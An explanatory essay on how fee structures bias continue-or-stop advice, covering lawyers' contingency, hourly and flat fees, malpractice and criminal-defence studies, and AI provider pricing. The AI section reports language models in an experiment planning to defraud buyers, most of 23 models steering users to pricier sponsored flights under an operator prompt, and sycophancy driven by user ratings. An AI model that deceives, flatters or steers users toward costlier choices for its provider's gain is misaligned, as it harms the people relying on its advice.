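# How fee structures affect candid advice to continue or stop, from lawyers and financial advisers to AI assistants

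## What different fees reward an adviser for saying

Go or no-go advice is advice on whether to continue a course of action, stop it, or escalate it by committing more money or time or taking on more risk. Lawyers give it when a client asks whether to accept a settlement, and financial advisers give it when a client asks whether to keep a falling fund. AI assistants now give it too, for example when a programmer asks whether to spend another day on a failing approach. The adviser, or the company behind the adviser, often earns more from one answer than from the other. A lawyer may charge an hourly fee, a flat fee for the whole case, or a contingency fee, which is a share of the money recovered and nothing if the case fails. A financial adviser may earn commission, a payment from the seller of whatever the client buys. Fee bias is the difference that such pay makes to the advice when the facts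 of the case are the same.

Fee bias is harmful largely because clients usually can't check what their advisers tell them. Economists call a service a credence good when its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the term to a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, whose typical example was repair work. An owner whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed a new part. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) puts lawyers and financial advisers in the same class as mechanics.

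Advice to continue or stop is, if anything, harder to check than a repair. A client who settles a lawsuit never learns what the verdict would have been. A client who goes to trial and loses can't tell whether the advice was bad or she was unlucky, and few people bring enough lawsuits to notice a pattern. She can pay for a second opinion, but that is just as hard to check. Otherwise she relies on the adviser's conscience, professional duties, and the incentives the fee creates.

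How a seller is paid also determines which kind of bad service to expect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car works but cannot see what the mechanic did. The mechanic then profits most by doing a small repair and billing for a large one (overcharging). If the customer can inspect the replaced parts, the mechanic is instead tempted to do a large repair when a small one would have been enough (overtreatment). The opposite error is doing too little work to fix the problem (undertreatment). The mechanic is no longer tempted to sell the wrong repair when both repairs earn the same profit.

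Field studies have found many cases of unneeded treatment, but not all of them are evidence of fee bias. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which one patient with nothing wrong visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The experimenters didn't vary the dentists' pay, so the result doesn't show whether fees, caution or error led to the recommendations. Research they cite on caesarean deliveries is stronger evidence of fee bias, because the share of caesareans responded to the gap between the fees for surgical and natural births.

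### One lawsuit under three fees

Suppose a client can settle now for $30,000 or go to a trial that pays $100,000 if she wins and nothing if she loses. The trial would take 100 more hours of her lawyer's time, and the lawyer could earn $200 an hour on other work. So the trial uses $20,000 worth of time, whoever pays for it. If her chance of winning is *p*, the trial is worth $100,000*p* − $20,000 to the client and lawyer together, and the settlement is worth $30,000. The trial is worth more if her chance of winning is above 50%.

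Neither of them decides on that sum, because each sees only a part of it.

| Fee | Lawyer's gain from trial over settlement | Lawyer gains when | Client's gain from trial over settlement | Client gains when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee, $300 an hour | 30,000 − 20,000 = 10,000 | always | (100,000*p* − 30,000) − 30,000 | *p* is above 60% |
| Contingency fee, one third | (33,333*p* − 20,000) − 10,000 | *p* is above 90% | 66,667*p* − 20,000 | *p* is above 30% |
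| Flat fee, already agreed | 0 − 20,000 = −20,000 | never | 100,000*p* − 30,000 | *p* is above 30% |

In a weak case, with a 20% chance of winning, the hourly lawyer still makes $10,000 by recommending trial. The client gives up a certain $30,000 for an expected $20,000 at trial and owes a $30,000 bill, which leaves her $40,000 worse off on average. In a good case, with a 70% chance, trial would raise the contingency client's expected share from $20,000 to about $46,700. But it would cut her lawyer's expected earnings, after the cost of the lawyer's time, from $10,000 to about $3,300, so the lawyer has a reason to recommend the settlement.

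*Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 2001) describes a general pattern in which lawyers who charge for their time lean toward trial and lawyers on a contingency fee lean toward settling.

The client's own thresholds make it a bit hard to say what unbiased advice would be. Under the contingency fee she pays nothing for extra hours, so she should want a trial at 40%, even though the case does not justify the lawyer's time. A lawyer who talks her out of it is serving himself, but he is also right about the joint sum. Between 50% and 90%, the same advice is wrong both for her and for the joint sum. So a recommendation that benefits the adviser financially doesn't show fee bias by itself; one has to see the advice change when the fee changes.

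In *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, Bebchuk and Guzman (1996) analyze how a client's fee arrangement affects settlement bargaining. In their example, the expected judgment is $1,000 and a trial takes $250 of lawyer time. A plaintiff paying by the hour will accept $750, and the defendant, knowing this, offers no more. On a contingency fee, she can hold out for the full $1,000. They add that this matters most when the client, rather than the lawyer, controls the case.

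The hourly lawyer's $10,000 gain depends on what else the lawyer could do with the time. It is the $100 difference between the $300 billing rate and what each hour would earn elsewhere, multiplied by 100 hours. If other clients are waiting at $300 an hour, the gain is zero, as it was for the mechanic with equal profits. If the lawyer has no other work, it is $30,000. Polinsky and Rubinfeld say in a note that a lawyer who could bill the same rate on other cases would be indifferent, although they expect the bias to appear in practice.

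The 90% threshold also changes with the fee terms. Bebchuk and Guzman cite contingency shares of 25 to 33 percent for a settlement before trial and 33 to 40 percent if the case goes to trial. With 25 percent for settling and 40 percent for a trial, the lawyer in the example would prefer trial above about 69%. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's proposal would lower the threshold further. The lawyer would bear the same fraction of the costs as he receives of the award, and a third party would pay for the rest of his time in return for an up-front fee. A lawyer who receives a third of the money and bears a third of the $20,000 cost would gain from trial above 50%.

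A more serious complication is that lawyers choose how hard to work. *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 2001) gives an example in which 10 hours of trial work give a 30% chance of winning $15,000 and 90 hours give a 90% chance. The lawyer's time is worth $100 an hour. An informed client paying by the hour would buy all 90 hours and demand $16,500, which the defendant would always accept. A lawyer on a 25% contingency fee would work only 10 hours, so the defendant expects to lose less at trial. The lawyer still does best by demanding $19,500, which only a defendant with high legal costs would accept, and the case settles 40% of the time. The contingency fee produces too few settlements in this example, but the lawyer only slightly prefers the high demand, expecting $2,025 from it and $1,875 from a demand that every defendant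 would accept.

In *Expertise, Contingent Fees, and Excessive Litigation*, Emons also concludes, against the usual view, that contingency fees generally cause too much litigation and an hourly fee gives the right amount. This model differs in assuming that weak cases need more work than strong ones and that only the lawyer knows which is which. Calandrillo (2024) defends the usual view, arguing that contingency fees push lawyers to settle cases that clients should take to trial. The prediction for contingency fees is therefore less certain than the one for hourly fees, and only evidence from real cases, which the next section covers, can show which effect is larger.

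### The same incentives in AI pricing

The companies that run AI assistants earn revenue in similar ways. Many charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model processes. Others sell subscriptions or advertising, and some charge only when the service reaches a defined result. The table shows which way each arrangement would push advice to continue or stop if the assistant's answers favored whatever earned the company more. These are predictions by analogy rather than findings.

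| How the provider earns | Closest human fee | Predicted push | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token price | Hourly fee | Continue: another attempt, a longer analysis | A price close to cost, or other customers waiting for the same computers |
| Subscription | Flat fee | Stop early or do less, to save computing costs; also agree with the user, to win the renewal | Users who notice poor work and cancel |
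| Advertising | Commission | Keep talking, and choose whichever option involves buying from an advertiser | Loss of users' trust; a strict separation of ads from answers |
| Outcome-based price | Contingency fee | Take the quickest result that counts; give up on costly cases | A price that is high compared with the cost of further attempts |

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) makes the first two predictions, but about the quality of work rather than advice: a per-token price can reward wordiness, and a subscription can reward settling for lower quality to save costs. Extending them to advice is a further step that also depends on spare capacity, as it did for the hourly lawyer. A provider with no spare computing capacity gains little from prolonging one customer's project at another's expense.

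Per-token billing also creates a simpler temptation to overcharge. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the user sees only the output, so a dishonest provider could report the same words as a longer string of tokens. This isn't fee bias, because it raises the bill without changing the advice.

The effect of subscriptions is the hardest to predict. Every further exchange costs the provider money and brings in nothing, as the extra 100 hours do for the lawyer on a flat fee. But unlike the lawyer's client, who has one lawsuit, the subscriber decides every month whether to stay. A pleased user renews, which would favour sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to shift its assessment toward what the user seems to want. Limiting costs favours a short answer and winning renewals favours a pleasing one, so the provider would benefit from a brief "keep going" to somebody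 attached to a failing business and a brief "stop" to somebody looking for permission to quit. If this is right, the bias under a subscription has no fixed direction, and a test that only counted how often an assistant recommends continuing could miss it.

Advertising rewards advice that leads to a purchase, whether that advice is to continue or to stop. A company that advertises new laptops, for example, gains when an assistant advises against another repair. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a provider that sets quality, advertising and subscription prices together, and it includes steered recommendations among the ways ads can make an answer less useful. But in the model, better service also makes the advertising worth more, which gives the provider a reason to improve it. OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026 that ads in ChatGPT had reached an annualized rate of $1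 billion.

Ji and colleagues note that OpenAI also says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The public record is consistent with this, though limited. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documentation as of May 2026 and found clearly labeled sponsored units, with ChatGPT's ads appearing below the response. It found no documented system that auctions places inside the generated text.

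Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favour outcome-based prices, on the ground that a provider who earns only from good results will put in the effort. The lawsuit gives some reason for doubt. A contingency lawyer earns only from results and still prefers to settle at a 70% chance of winning, because he carries the whole cost of going on and collects a third of the gain. Much also depends on what counts as a result. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe Amazon's suggested pricing for AI recruitment, with one fee for each successful candidate screened and another for each successful hire. Neither fee pays for the advice not to hire anyone. (For an agent that can simply try again, the comparison turns on the cost and success rate of each run, which a later section calculates.)

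### How revenue could reach a model's advice

An AI assistant differs greatly from the lawyer in this comparison because the model is not paid. It earns nothing by recommending another week of debugging, whereas a lawyer who recommends trial keeps the $10,000. The model may also have no information about how its provider charges. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that treating AI agents as if they sought money rests partly on "conflating AI agents with their providers". They expect agents to take on their providers' goals by design or through training.

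*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) shows that how much a language model defrauds buyers can depend on the objective it is given. In the experiment, language models played the expert seller in a credence-goods market. When models also played the buyers and no liability rule protected them, no interaction succeeded. The sellers priced aggressively and consistently planned to defraud, and the buyers stayed away. Adding concern for others to the sellers' objective reduced the fraud.

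A fee can affect an AI assistant's answer only through the operator's instructions, the provider's training and selection of models, or the product's defaults.

Operator instructions are the plainest way for a commission to influence an AI assistant's advice. An operator is a business that builds a service on a model, and it can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of anything the user writes. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsored airlines without requiring it. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. Because the commission was a sentence in the prompt, a tester can delete it and compare the advice. However, the users in the experiment had already decided to fly, so it measured which flight a model recommends,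 not whether it would advise someone against travelling.

Bias from training and selection is harder to see, and it can appear without anyone intending it. In May 2025 OpenAI described what had gone wrong with a sycophantic ChatGPT update. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI also tests candidate models on small groups of users and looks at ratings, preferences and usage patterns. None of these measures is revenue, but approval and usage plausibly go along with renewals, so a provider that keeps the versions people like and use most could select for profitable advice without mentioning money to the model. The link to profit is an inference, and deleting a line from a prompt would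 not test it.

Product defaults include how long a model reasons, how much it writes, and which model answers. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes the motive to secretly substitute a cheaper model, which is hard to detect from the responses alone. A default that shortens the reasoning could indirectly change advice to continue or stop, if the model gives up on a problem that more work would have solved.

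The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default. Fortune (2026) reported that people on the Pro versions of two related products could not change it. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

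Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the episode as preliminary support for their model, since cheaper reasoning means more profit for the provider. Anthropic said it lowered the setting because at high effort the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Medium effort also made users' usage limits last longer. Either explanation would account for the change, so the episode isn't evidence for one over the other. The reversal is consistent with another incentive that subscriptions create, which is to keep customers satisfied. The complaints were about the quality of the code, so it remains unknown whether the lower setting made the agent quicker to advise giving up.

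## Lawsuits: contingency fees and hourly fees

A lawyer's first advice on whether to go ahead usually comes when somebody describes an injury and asks whether to sue. A contingency lawyer who takes the case is not paid for her time if it fails. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns the same rate on a weak case as on a strong one, provided the client pays the bills. So the contingency lawyer has a reason to turn weak cases away, which writers on legal fees call screening. A client can therefore take her refusal as some evidence that the case is weak.

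How much a client learns from a contingency lawyer's refusal depends on the lawyer's fee and the amounts at stake. In the lawsuit from the previous section, a trial takes $20,000 worth of the lawyer's time and pays $100,000 if the client wins. With no settlement on offer, a lawyer on a one-third fee needs a 60% chance of winning to cover her time, but the case is worth bringing for the client and lawyer together whenever the chance is above 20%. The lawyer would therefore refuse many cases that were worth bringing, and a client she refuses can conclude only that the chance of winning is probably below 60%.

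### What a refusal means

Contingency lawyers turn away many potential clients. In *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, Kritzer (2002) asked Wisconsin lawyers how many potential clients had contacted them in the previous year and how many they had accepted. The 455 lawyers who answered accepted 34% of about 70,000 contacts. A handful of very busy practices accepted only 8%; without them, the overall figure is 42%. Kritzer also reports a Texas survey by Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, in which about a quarter of calls led to a signed agreement. The share was less than a fifth among lawyers with the largest cases.

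The Wisconsin lawyers also estimated how often they refused cases for each reason. Doubt about liability, meaning whether the other side was legally at fault, accounted for 47% of refusals. Another 17% were for damages too small to be worth pursuing, and 13% were for both reasons. In 11%, the case was outside the lawyer's field, and the rest were for other reasons. So in more than a quarter of refusals, the lawyer wasn't doubting that the client was in the right. A client who hears only "no" can't tell why the lawyer refused, so it is worth asking.

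Lawyers' refusals to take cases because of cost seem to be a particular problem in medical malpractice, where cases are expensive and people who sue often lose. In *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, Shepherd surveyed attorneys across the United States and found that the economics of litigation force many contingency lawyers to reject legitimate malpractice cases.

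A contingency lawyer may also accept a case without thinking the client would win at trial. She earns a share of whatever the client recovers, and in many cases the easiest way to earn it is a quick settlement. Her acceptance therefore shows only that she expects some payment for a tolerable amount of work.

### Where states limited contingency fees

If contingency fees keep weak cases out of court, limiting those fees should let more weak cases in. Helland and Tabarrok (2003) tested this in two ways in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*. They compared US states in 1992 using a difference-in-differences test, which tries to remove differences between states that are unrelated to the fee rules. They also followed malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingency fees. They concluded from both tests that hourly fees encourage low-quality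 suits and delay settlement.

Plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement in states that restricted contingency fees, compared with 5% in states that let lawyers take their usual third, according to Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005). In *Judge and Jury* (2006), Helland and Tabarrok specify that these were malpractice suits. Malpractice cases also took 22% longer to settle in the restricting states, and in Florida the time to settlement rose by 13% in the 300 days after the 1985 fee limits. Tabarrok does not say whether the 18% and 5% figures adjust for other differences between the states.

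The gap in dropped cases is large, but the explanation for it depends on a change in billing that nobody observed. Helland and Tabarrok infer that lawyers responded to the legal limits on contingency fees by charging more clients by the hour. Tabarrok thought this was obvious, and compared it to a ban on tips, which would raise waiters' wages. But *fees of the assumption* (Giacalone, 2005) quotes the legal commentator Walter Olson, who doubted that lawyers facing a cap would simply switch to hourly fees. In *More on Contingent Fees* (2005), Tabarrok conceded that "there could be other explanations" for the results.

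One such explanation is that the lawyers stayed on contingency fees rather than switching to hourly billing, and dropped more cases because the cap reduced what they could earn by finishing them. If a cap cuts the lawyer's share from a third to 25%, she needs an 80% chance of winning, instead of 60%, to justify the trial in the earlier example. A lawyer who was optimistic when she filed would then be quicker to drop the case after a discouraging expert report.

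States that limited lawyers' fees had more dropped cases, which fits a rival prediction less well. Dwyer (2006), in *Medical Malpractice Reform*, argued that fee limits should reduce frivolous suits, because lawyers with less to gain would demand better odds before filing. If lawyers had mainly become choosier in this way, one would expect fewer dropped cases in those states. The limits can be severe, and Dwyer cites an estimate that California's reduced lawyers' average fees in malpractice trials by 46%.

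States also tended to pass fee limits alongside other changes. *Settlement Out of Court*, a study of malpractice claims, lists them among reforms that included caps on awards, screening panels and shorter deadlines for suing. Any of these could affect how often plaintiffs give up. A difference-in-differences test removes only the effects that the comparison cases share, so a malpractice reform passed alongside a fee limit could distort the result unless the test controlled for it. The Florida comparison has the advantage of covering a single state, but anything else that changed there around 1985 could still distort its result.

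Even if hourly billing did cause the difference, dropped cases are an ambiguous measure of advice. Perhaps the lawyer should have told the client not to sue, but the client might also have run out of money, or her lawyer might have seen that the evidence was bad and frankly advised her to stop. In that last situation, more dropped suits would be a sign of candor. I put most weight on the narrower conclusion that limits on contingency fees probably let weaker malpractice cases into court.

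### Hours worked and demands made

Lawyers' hours show whether the fee changes how far they push a case. Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985), in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, used interviews with 371 hourly lawyers and 267 contingency lawyers about cases drawn at random from twelve state and federal courts. The cases differed in more than the fee, so the researchers used regression to estimate how long each group would have spent on a similar case, allowing for 30 other factors such as the money at stake, the complexity of the dispute and what the other side did.

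| Type of case | Estimated hours, hourly lawyer | Estimated hours, contingency lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case of the hourly lawyers | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Typical case of the contingency lawyers | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Typical case of both groups combined | 49.5 | 45.7 |

These differences are small and don't all go in the same direction. The gap was clearer in cases worth $6,000 or less, where contingency lawyers worked about seven hours less than hourly lawyers. That is nearly 22% of the time an hourly lawyer would spend on a typical $6,000 case. Such cases were common, since the median state case in the project's data involved about $4,500. In larger cases, contingency lawyers were estimated to work more hours, but the difference was not statistically significant.

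Contingency lawyers' hours rose faster with the money at stake than hourly lawyers' did, which fits a modest version of the theory, since contingency lawyers earn a share of that money. But 71% of the hourly lawyers were defending, and defense lawyers face different choices from plaintiffs' lawyers. When Kritzer and colleagues looked separately at hourly lawyers for plaintiffs, they fell between the other two groups. The researchers still concluded that the fee itself had an effect.

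The seven-hour gap also doesn't show whether contingency lawyers did too little or hourly lawyers did too much. In a separate analysis, the same researchers detected no relationship between contingency lawyers' hours and the results they got, so it isn't clear that the clients of these lawyers lost anything.

A follow-up, *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* (Kritzer, 1987), found a bigger difference in what lawyers asked for. It classified the offers and demands made by lawyers in the same project. Among contingency lawyers, 77% had negotiated purely over money, compared with 51% of hourly lawyers. Only 3% of contingency lawyers had made no demand for money, compared with 19% of hourly lawyers. Screening again explains some of this, because contingency lawyers normally refuse cases that can't produce money. But among cases whose stakes the lawyer could express in dollars, 78% of contingency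 lawyers and 63% of hourly lawyers had negotiated purely over money.

Kritzer illustrates the problem with the example of a woman who bought a faulty car and lost her job because it kept breaking down. A replacement car with a long warranty might suit her and the dealer better than a damages payment, but her lawyer can't take a one-third fee from a car. If the lawyer never raises the idea, she will choose between suing for money and giving up, unaware of the third option. Kritzer explains that people tend to pick the option that benefits them when a choice has no definite right answer, and he doesn't accuse lawyers of dishonesty.

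He found no systematic difference in how much time the two groups spent negotiating. That is a bit surprising if contingency lawyers are in a hurry to settle, although a lawyer can just as easily accept a poor offer after a long negotiation.

### Whether contingency lawyers settle too early

The main criticism of contingency lawyers is that they take the first reasonable offer. Calandrillo uses behavioral economics to make this argument and proposes a hybrid fee that would pay lawyers partly for their effort while still rewarding good results. In an example from Kritzer's 2002 article, a lawyer earns more per hour by settling, even if she is certain to win at trial. Settling for $10,000 after 10 to 20 hours of work earns her $125 to $250 an hour, while winning $25,000 at trial after 100 to 150 hours earns her only $55 to $83, although the client would keep more than twice as much by going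 to trial.

In 1970 Murray Schwartz and Daniel Mitchell made a related economic argument, that a contingency lawyer would put in fewer hours than an informed client would want. Each extra hour of work raises the expected award, but by less than the hour before. An informed client who pays an hourly fee equal to the value of the lawyer's time buys hours until one more would add only that fee to the award. A contingency lawyer receives only a share of what each hour adds, so she stops when her share of the addition equals the value of an hour of her time. With a one-third share, she stops when another hour would still add three times that value to the award.

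Danzon, in *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation*, showed that this result depends on how lawyers compete. If they compete by offering clients the largest amount after fees, (1 − *a*)*V*, and competition pushes the expected fee *aV* down to the cost of the time, *wL*, the client receives *V* − *wL*. This is the amount the informed hourly client was trying to maximize, so to be hired, a lawyer has to offer the number of hours that client would have bought. In this model, the contingency fee does not lead lawyers to work too few hours, and clients who dislike risk are better off with it.

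The main question is whether clients can shop for lawyers in this way. They would have to compare offers they cannot easily evaluate, and someone would have to make sure the chosen lawyer did the promised work. Danzon relies on repeat business and referrals, especially from other lawyers who can judge the work, but she acknowledges that her evidence doesn't prove monitoring is perfect. Part of that evidence is that contingency percentages hardly changed between 1950 and 1980, while the number of lawyers per person rose by about 70%. Under Schwartz and Mitchell's assumptions, lawyers should have competed by cutting their percentages.

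The stability of fees can also count against Danzon's argument. Engstrom and Holland Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, note that fees vary little with time, context or quality, and treat this as evidence that lawyers do not compete on price. Lawyers could in principle compete on effort alone, as in Danzon's account, but a client who carefully compared what she would take home would also care about the percentage, so it is odd that competition does not change it.

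Competition over promised results could also make advice less candid. If clients choose the lawyer who predicts the largest recovery, that lawyer can later, without good monitoring, talk them down to an ordinary settlement. Kritzer notes that lawyers have various ways to manipulate what clients expect. The same lawyer could therefore be too quick to recommend suing and later too quick to recommend settling. None of the studies here measured whether this happens more under contingency fees.

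Kritzer responds to the criticism that contingency-fee lawyers settle too early by arguing that they care about the next case as well as the present one. In his Wisconsin survey, lawyers got on average 25% of their clients through referrals from other clients, 19% through other lawyers and 19% from existing clients. People compare settlements with coworkers and neighbors who had similar injuries. Insurers also make better offers to lawyers who have shown they will go to trial, so a lawyer known for accepting low settlements loses money on every later case. One lawyer he observed spent about 300 hours on a case and settled it on the eve of trial for $60,000, netting about $40 an hour against a normal billing rate of $175.

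This argument has some force, but satisfied clients aren't always well advised. According to Kritzer, clients almost never pay for an independent valuation of an offer. A lawyer can therefore satisfy a client by lowering her expectations as well as by winning her more money. Lawyers also took less than their agreed fee in 18% of the Wisconsin cases that recovered money. Some told Kritzer they did so because a lawyer shouldn't receive more than the client. Others did so because a smaller fee made the client more likely to accept a settlement. Reducing the fee for that reason may be generous, or it may close a case that should have continued.

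Hyman, Black and Silver also found in *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* that firms often reduce or waive fees when recoveries are low. At the 124 firms they studied, occasional blockbuster cases brought in an overwhelming share of the fees. That gives firms a strong reason to protect the reputation that attracts large cases, but also a reason not to spend an extra week on a modest one.

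The evidence on settlement times does not resolve the dispute. Helland and Tabarrok found that cases settle faster under contingency fees, which could mean that hourly lawyers waste time or that contingency lawyers give in too soon. This finding is harder to reconcile with Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model, in which contingency lawyers demand too much and settle too rarely, although the model concerns how often cases settle rather than how quickly. Deciding between these accounts would require comparing settlements with what similar cases were worth at trial. The 5% figure for dropped cases in states without fee limits is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that contingency lawyers in malpractice mostly turn clients down before filing rather than abandon them partway through.

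### From lawyers' behavior to lawyers' advice

Contingency and hourly lawyers tend to have different kinds of clients. In the sample that Kritzer and colleagues used to estimate hours, individuals made up 84% of the contingency lawyers' clients and 29% of the hourly lawyers' clients. Most of the others were organizations, which can afford to lose a case and often have their own lawyers to check the advice. The overlap is especially small in torts, the branch of law that covers injuries. Among the lawyers interviewed whose cases involved only torts, 210 worked for contingency fees and 14 represented plaintiffs by the hour.

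Differences in clients' wealth and injury rates also complicate the comparison between contingency and hourly fees. Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, found that people from poor zip codes make claims, sue and recover money at higher rates than people from richer ones. Higher injury rates explain at least part of the difference. People from poor zip codes often couldn't pay by the hour, so without a contingency lawyer, whose advice may be biased, they might have no lawyer at all. Regression can adjust for the size of a case or the type of client, but not for facts that only the lawyer knew when agreeing to the fee.

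More importantly, none of these studies recorded what lawyers told their clients about the odds. They counted filings, dropped cases, hours, demands and days to settlement. Kritzer came closest, because he watched lawyers at work in three practices, but he studied contingency work and had no matched group of hourly lawyers.

Fee bias could affect either a lawyer's forecast or the recommendation that follows. A lawyer might honestly tell a client that she has a 60% chance of winning, then recommend a settlement that suits the lawyer. The client could use that forecast to evaluate the settlement herself and object. Or the lawyer might sincerely come to believe that the chance is 40% because that estimate supports the same recommendation, and the client would have no way to correct for it. Court records would show the same early settlement in both cases. An experiment could separate the two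 by giving lawyers identical case files, assigning the fee structure at random, and asking each lawyer for a forecast before asking for a recommendation.

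## Criminal defence: when North Carolina moved lawyers to flat fees

Clients and lawyers in civil lawsuits usually agree on the fee themselves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the fee from the kind of case that goes with it. In June 2017 North Carolina made that choice for some of its criminal lawyers. Six counties began paying court-appointed lawyers a flat fee for each case, while the others kept paying by the hour. (Most US states forbid contingency fees in criminal cases.)

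The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to anyone who faces imprisonment and can't afford one. Many North Carolina counties meet this duty by appointing private lawyers in rotation from a list. These lawyers generally can't refuse a case, so they can rarely screen out weak ones as a contingency lawyer would.

Before the change, a lawyer in the six counties earned $55 an hour for misdemeanors, the less serious class of crimes. Afterwards, she earned a flat $185 for an ordinary misdemeanor. Officials based the new fees on the average hours in lawyers' past fee claims, according to North Carolina Indigent Defense Services' *Uniform Fee Pilot* (2018). At the old rate, $185 paid for about 3.4 hours, and lawyers in those counties had been spending 3.3 hours on such cases. Average pay therefore stayed about the same, but lawyers no longer earned more for extra work. A lawyer who closed a case in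 one hour now earned $185 instead of $55, and one who spent ten hours on a case earned $185 instead of $550.

*Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) models how much effort a lawyer puts into a case. She adds effort until the burden of one more unit equals its value to her. Under an hourly fee, that value is (1 − θ)*wH*′ + θ*X*′, where *w* is the hourly rate, *H*′ is the extra time she bills, *X*′ is the improvement in the client's expected result, and θ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to the client rather than to money. A flat fee removes the first term, so she works less unless she cares only about the client (θ = 1).

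The model does not predict how large the effect is, because many appointed lawyers do this work out of a sense of public duty. In a 2019 state survey that Lee cites, they earned an average of only $15.62 an hour after overheads.

### Comparing the counties

Lee estimated the effect with difference-in-differences, the method that Helland and Tabarrok applied to malpractice claims. Suppose the conviction rate in the six counties had risen by 6 percentage points after the change. A new statewide police policy, rather than the flat fee, could have caused some of that rise. If the rate in the hourly counties rose by 1 point over the same period, Lee would subtract that point and attribute the other 5 to the flat fee. Permanent differences between counties, such as a harsh local judge, don't affect the estimate because the method compares changes.

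The subtraction works only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the new fee. Their trends were roughly parallel in 2015 and 2016. Officials chose the six counties by ranking counties on how well defendants fared and picking from the middle, favoring those with enough lawyers to cope if some left. The choice was therefore not random, although *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, Lee's newer abstract for the study, calls it arbitrary. Picking from the middle is reassuring, because counties with unusually good results might have fallen back toward the average even without the new fee.

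The data covered 19,605 misdemeanor cases in the six counties and 145,921 in 74 others, from 2015 to 2019. Lee also controlled for each lawyer's identity, so lasting differences in skill or dedication between lawyers should not distort the result.

| Measure | Six counties before the change | Estimated effect of the flat fee | Random groups of counties with an effect as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 44.6% of cases | +4.7 points (11%) | 7.4% |
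| Guilty pleas | 40.1% of cases | +4.7 points (12%) | 7.7% |
| Convictions on the most serious original charge | 28.7% of cases | +4.4 points (15%) | 3.8% |
| Sentences of incarceration | 12.6% of cases | +4.6 points (37%) | 0.9% |
| Hours the lawyer reported | 3.7 per case | −11% | 0.4% |
| Time to close the case | 106 days | −25% | 4.7% |
| Cases closed on the day lawyer and client first met | 12.0% of cases | +4.3 points (36%) | 1.5% |

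The last column comes from a placebo test. Lee ran it because, with only six counties, an unrelated event in two or three of them could look like an effect of the fee. Lee drew 1,000 random groups of six counties, treated each group as if it had switched to flat fees, and calculated the "effect" each time. About 9 of the groups showed a change in incarceration at least as large as the real one, while about 77 did so for guilty pleas. Researchers usually want fewer than 50 in 1,000, so the rise in guilty pleas, which bears most directly on lawyers' advice, is less certain than the rise in incarceration.

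Dismissals fell by 4.0 percentage points, from 53.4% of cases. Before the change, convictions and dismissals together made up 98% of cases, so very few ended in acquittal. The extra guilty pleas therefore probably replaced mostly dismissals, not trials. Instead of pleading guilty, many of these defendants could perhaps have held out until the prosecutor dropped the case.

Lee doubts that reported hours fell just because lawyers stopped padding them once the state no longer paid by the hour. In the state survey, more than 46% of lawyers said they claimed fewer hours than they had worked in some cases each month, partly because judges could humiliate them by cutting a claim in open court. Lawyers in the six counties also reported fewer round numbers after the change, which suggests that their records became more accurate. The time taken to close a case, which is harder to pad, also fell.

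Another possible problem is that lawyers in the six counties could ask a judge for hourly pay when a case needed exceptional work. Lee left these cases, roughly a tenth of the total in those counties, out of the main estimates. Lawyers may well have fought these cases hardest, so leaving them out only in the flat-fee counties could exaggerate the effect. But the results were similar when Lee included them.

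A change in which lawyers took appointed cases doesn't seem to explain the results either. Lawyers with steady private work were about 9 percentage points more likely to stop taking these cases under the flat fee, but Lee found no significant change in the number or average experience of the lawyers in each county.

The legislature hoped flat fees would save money or at least make spending more predictable. Lee found no detectable saving on lawyers and estimated that the six counties incarcerated about 210 more people a year.

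### Why South Carolina looked different

South Carolina made a similar change in late 2012, replacing hourly fees for its appointed private lawyers with $900 a case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that lawyers then reported 48% fewer hours on similar cases. Part of the drop could be because lawyers stopped padding their hours, but they also appeared in court less, which other people could observe. The share of cases in which the lawyer never went to court rose from about 19% to almost 35%. When lawyers did go, they spent about 30% less time there.

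However, Schwall detected no effect on defendants. He compared private lawyers' clients with clients of public defenders, whose state salaries did not change. Relative to public defenders' clients, private lawyers' clients pleaded guilty 1.2 percentage points less often after the switch, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Their sentences and chances of a reduced charge did not change significantly either.

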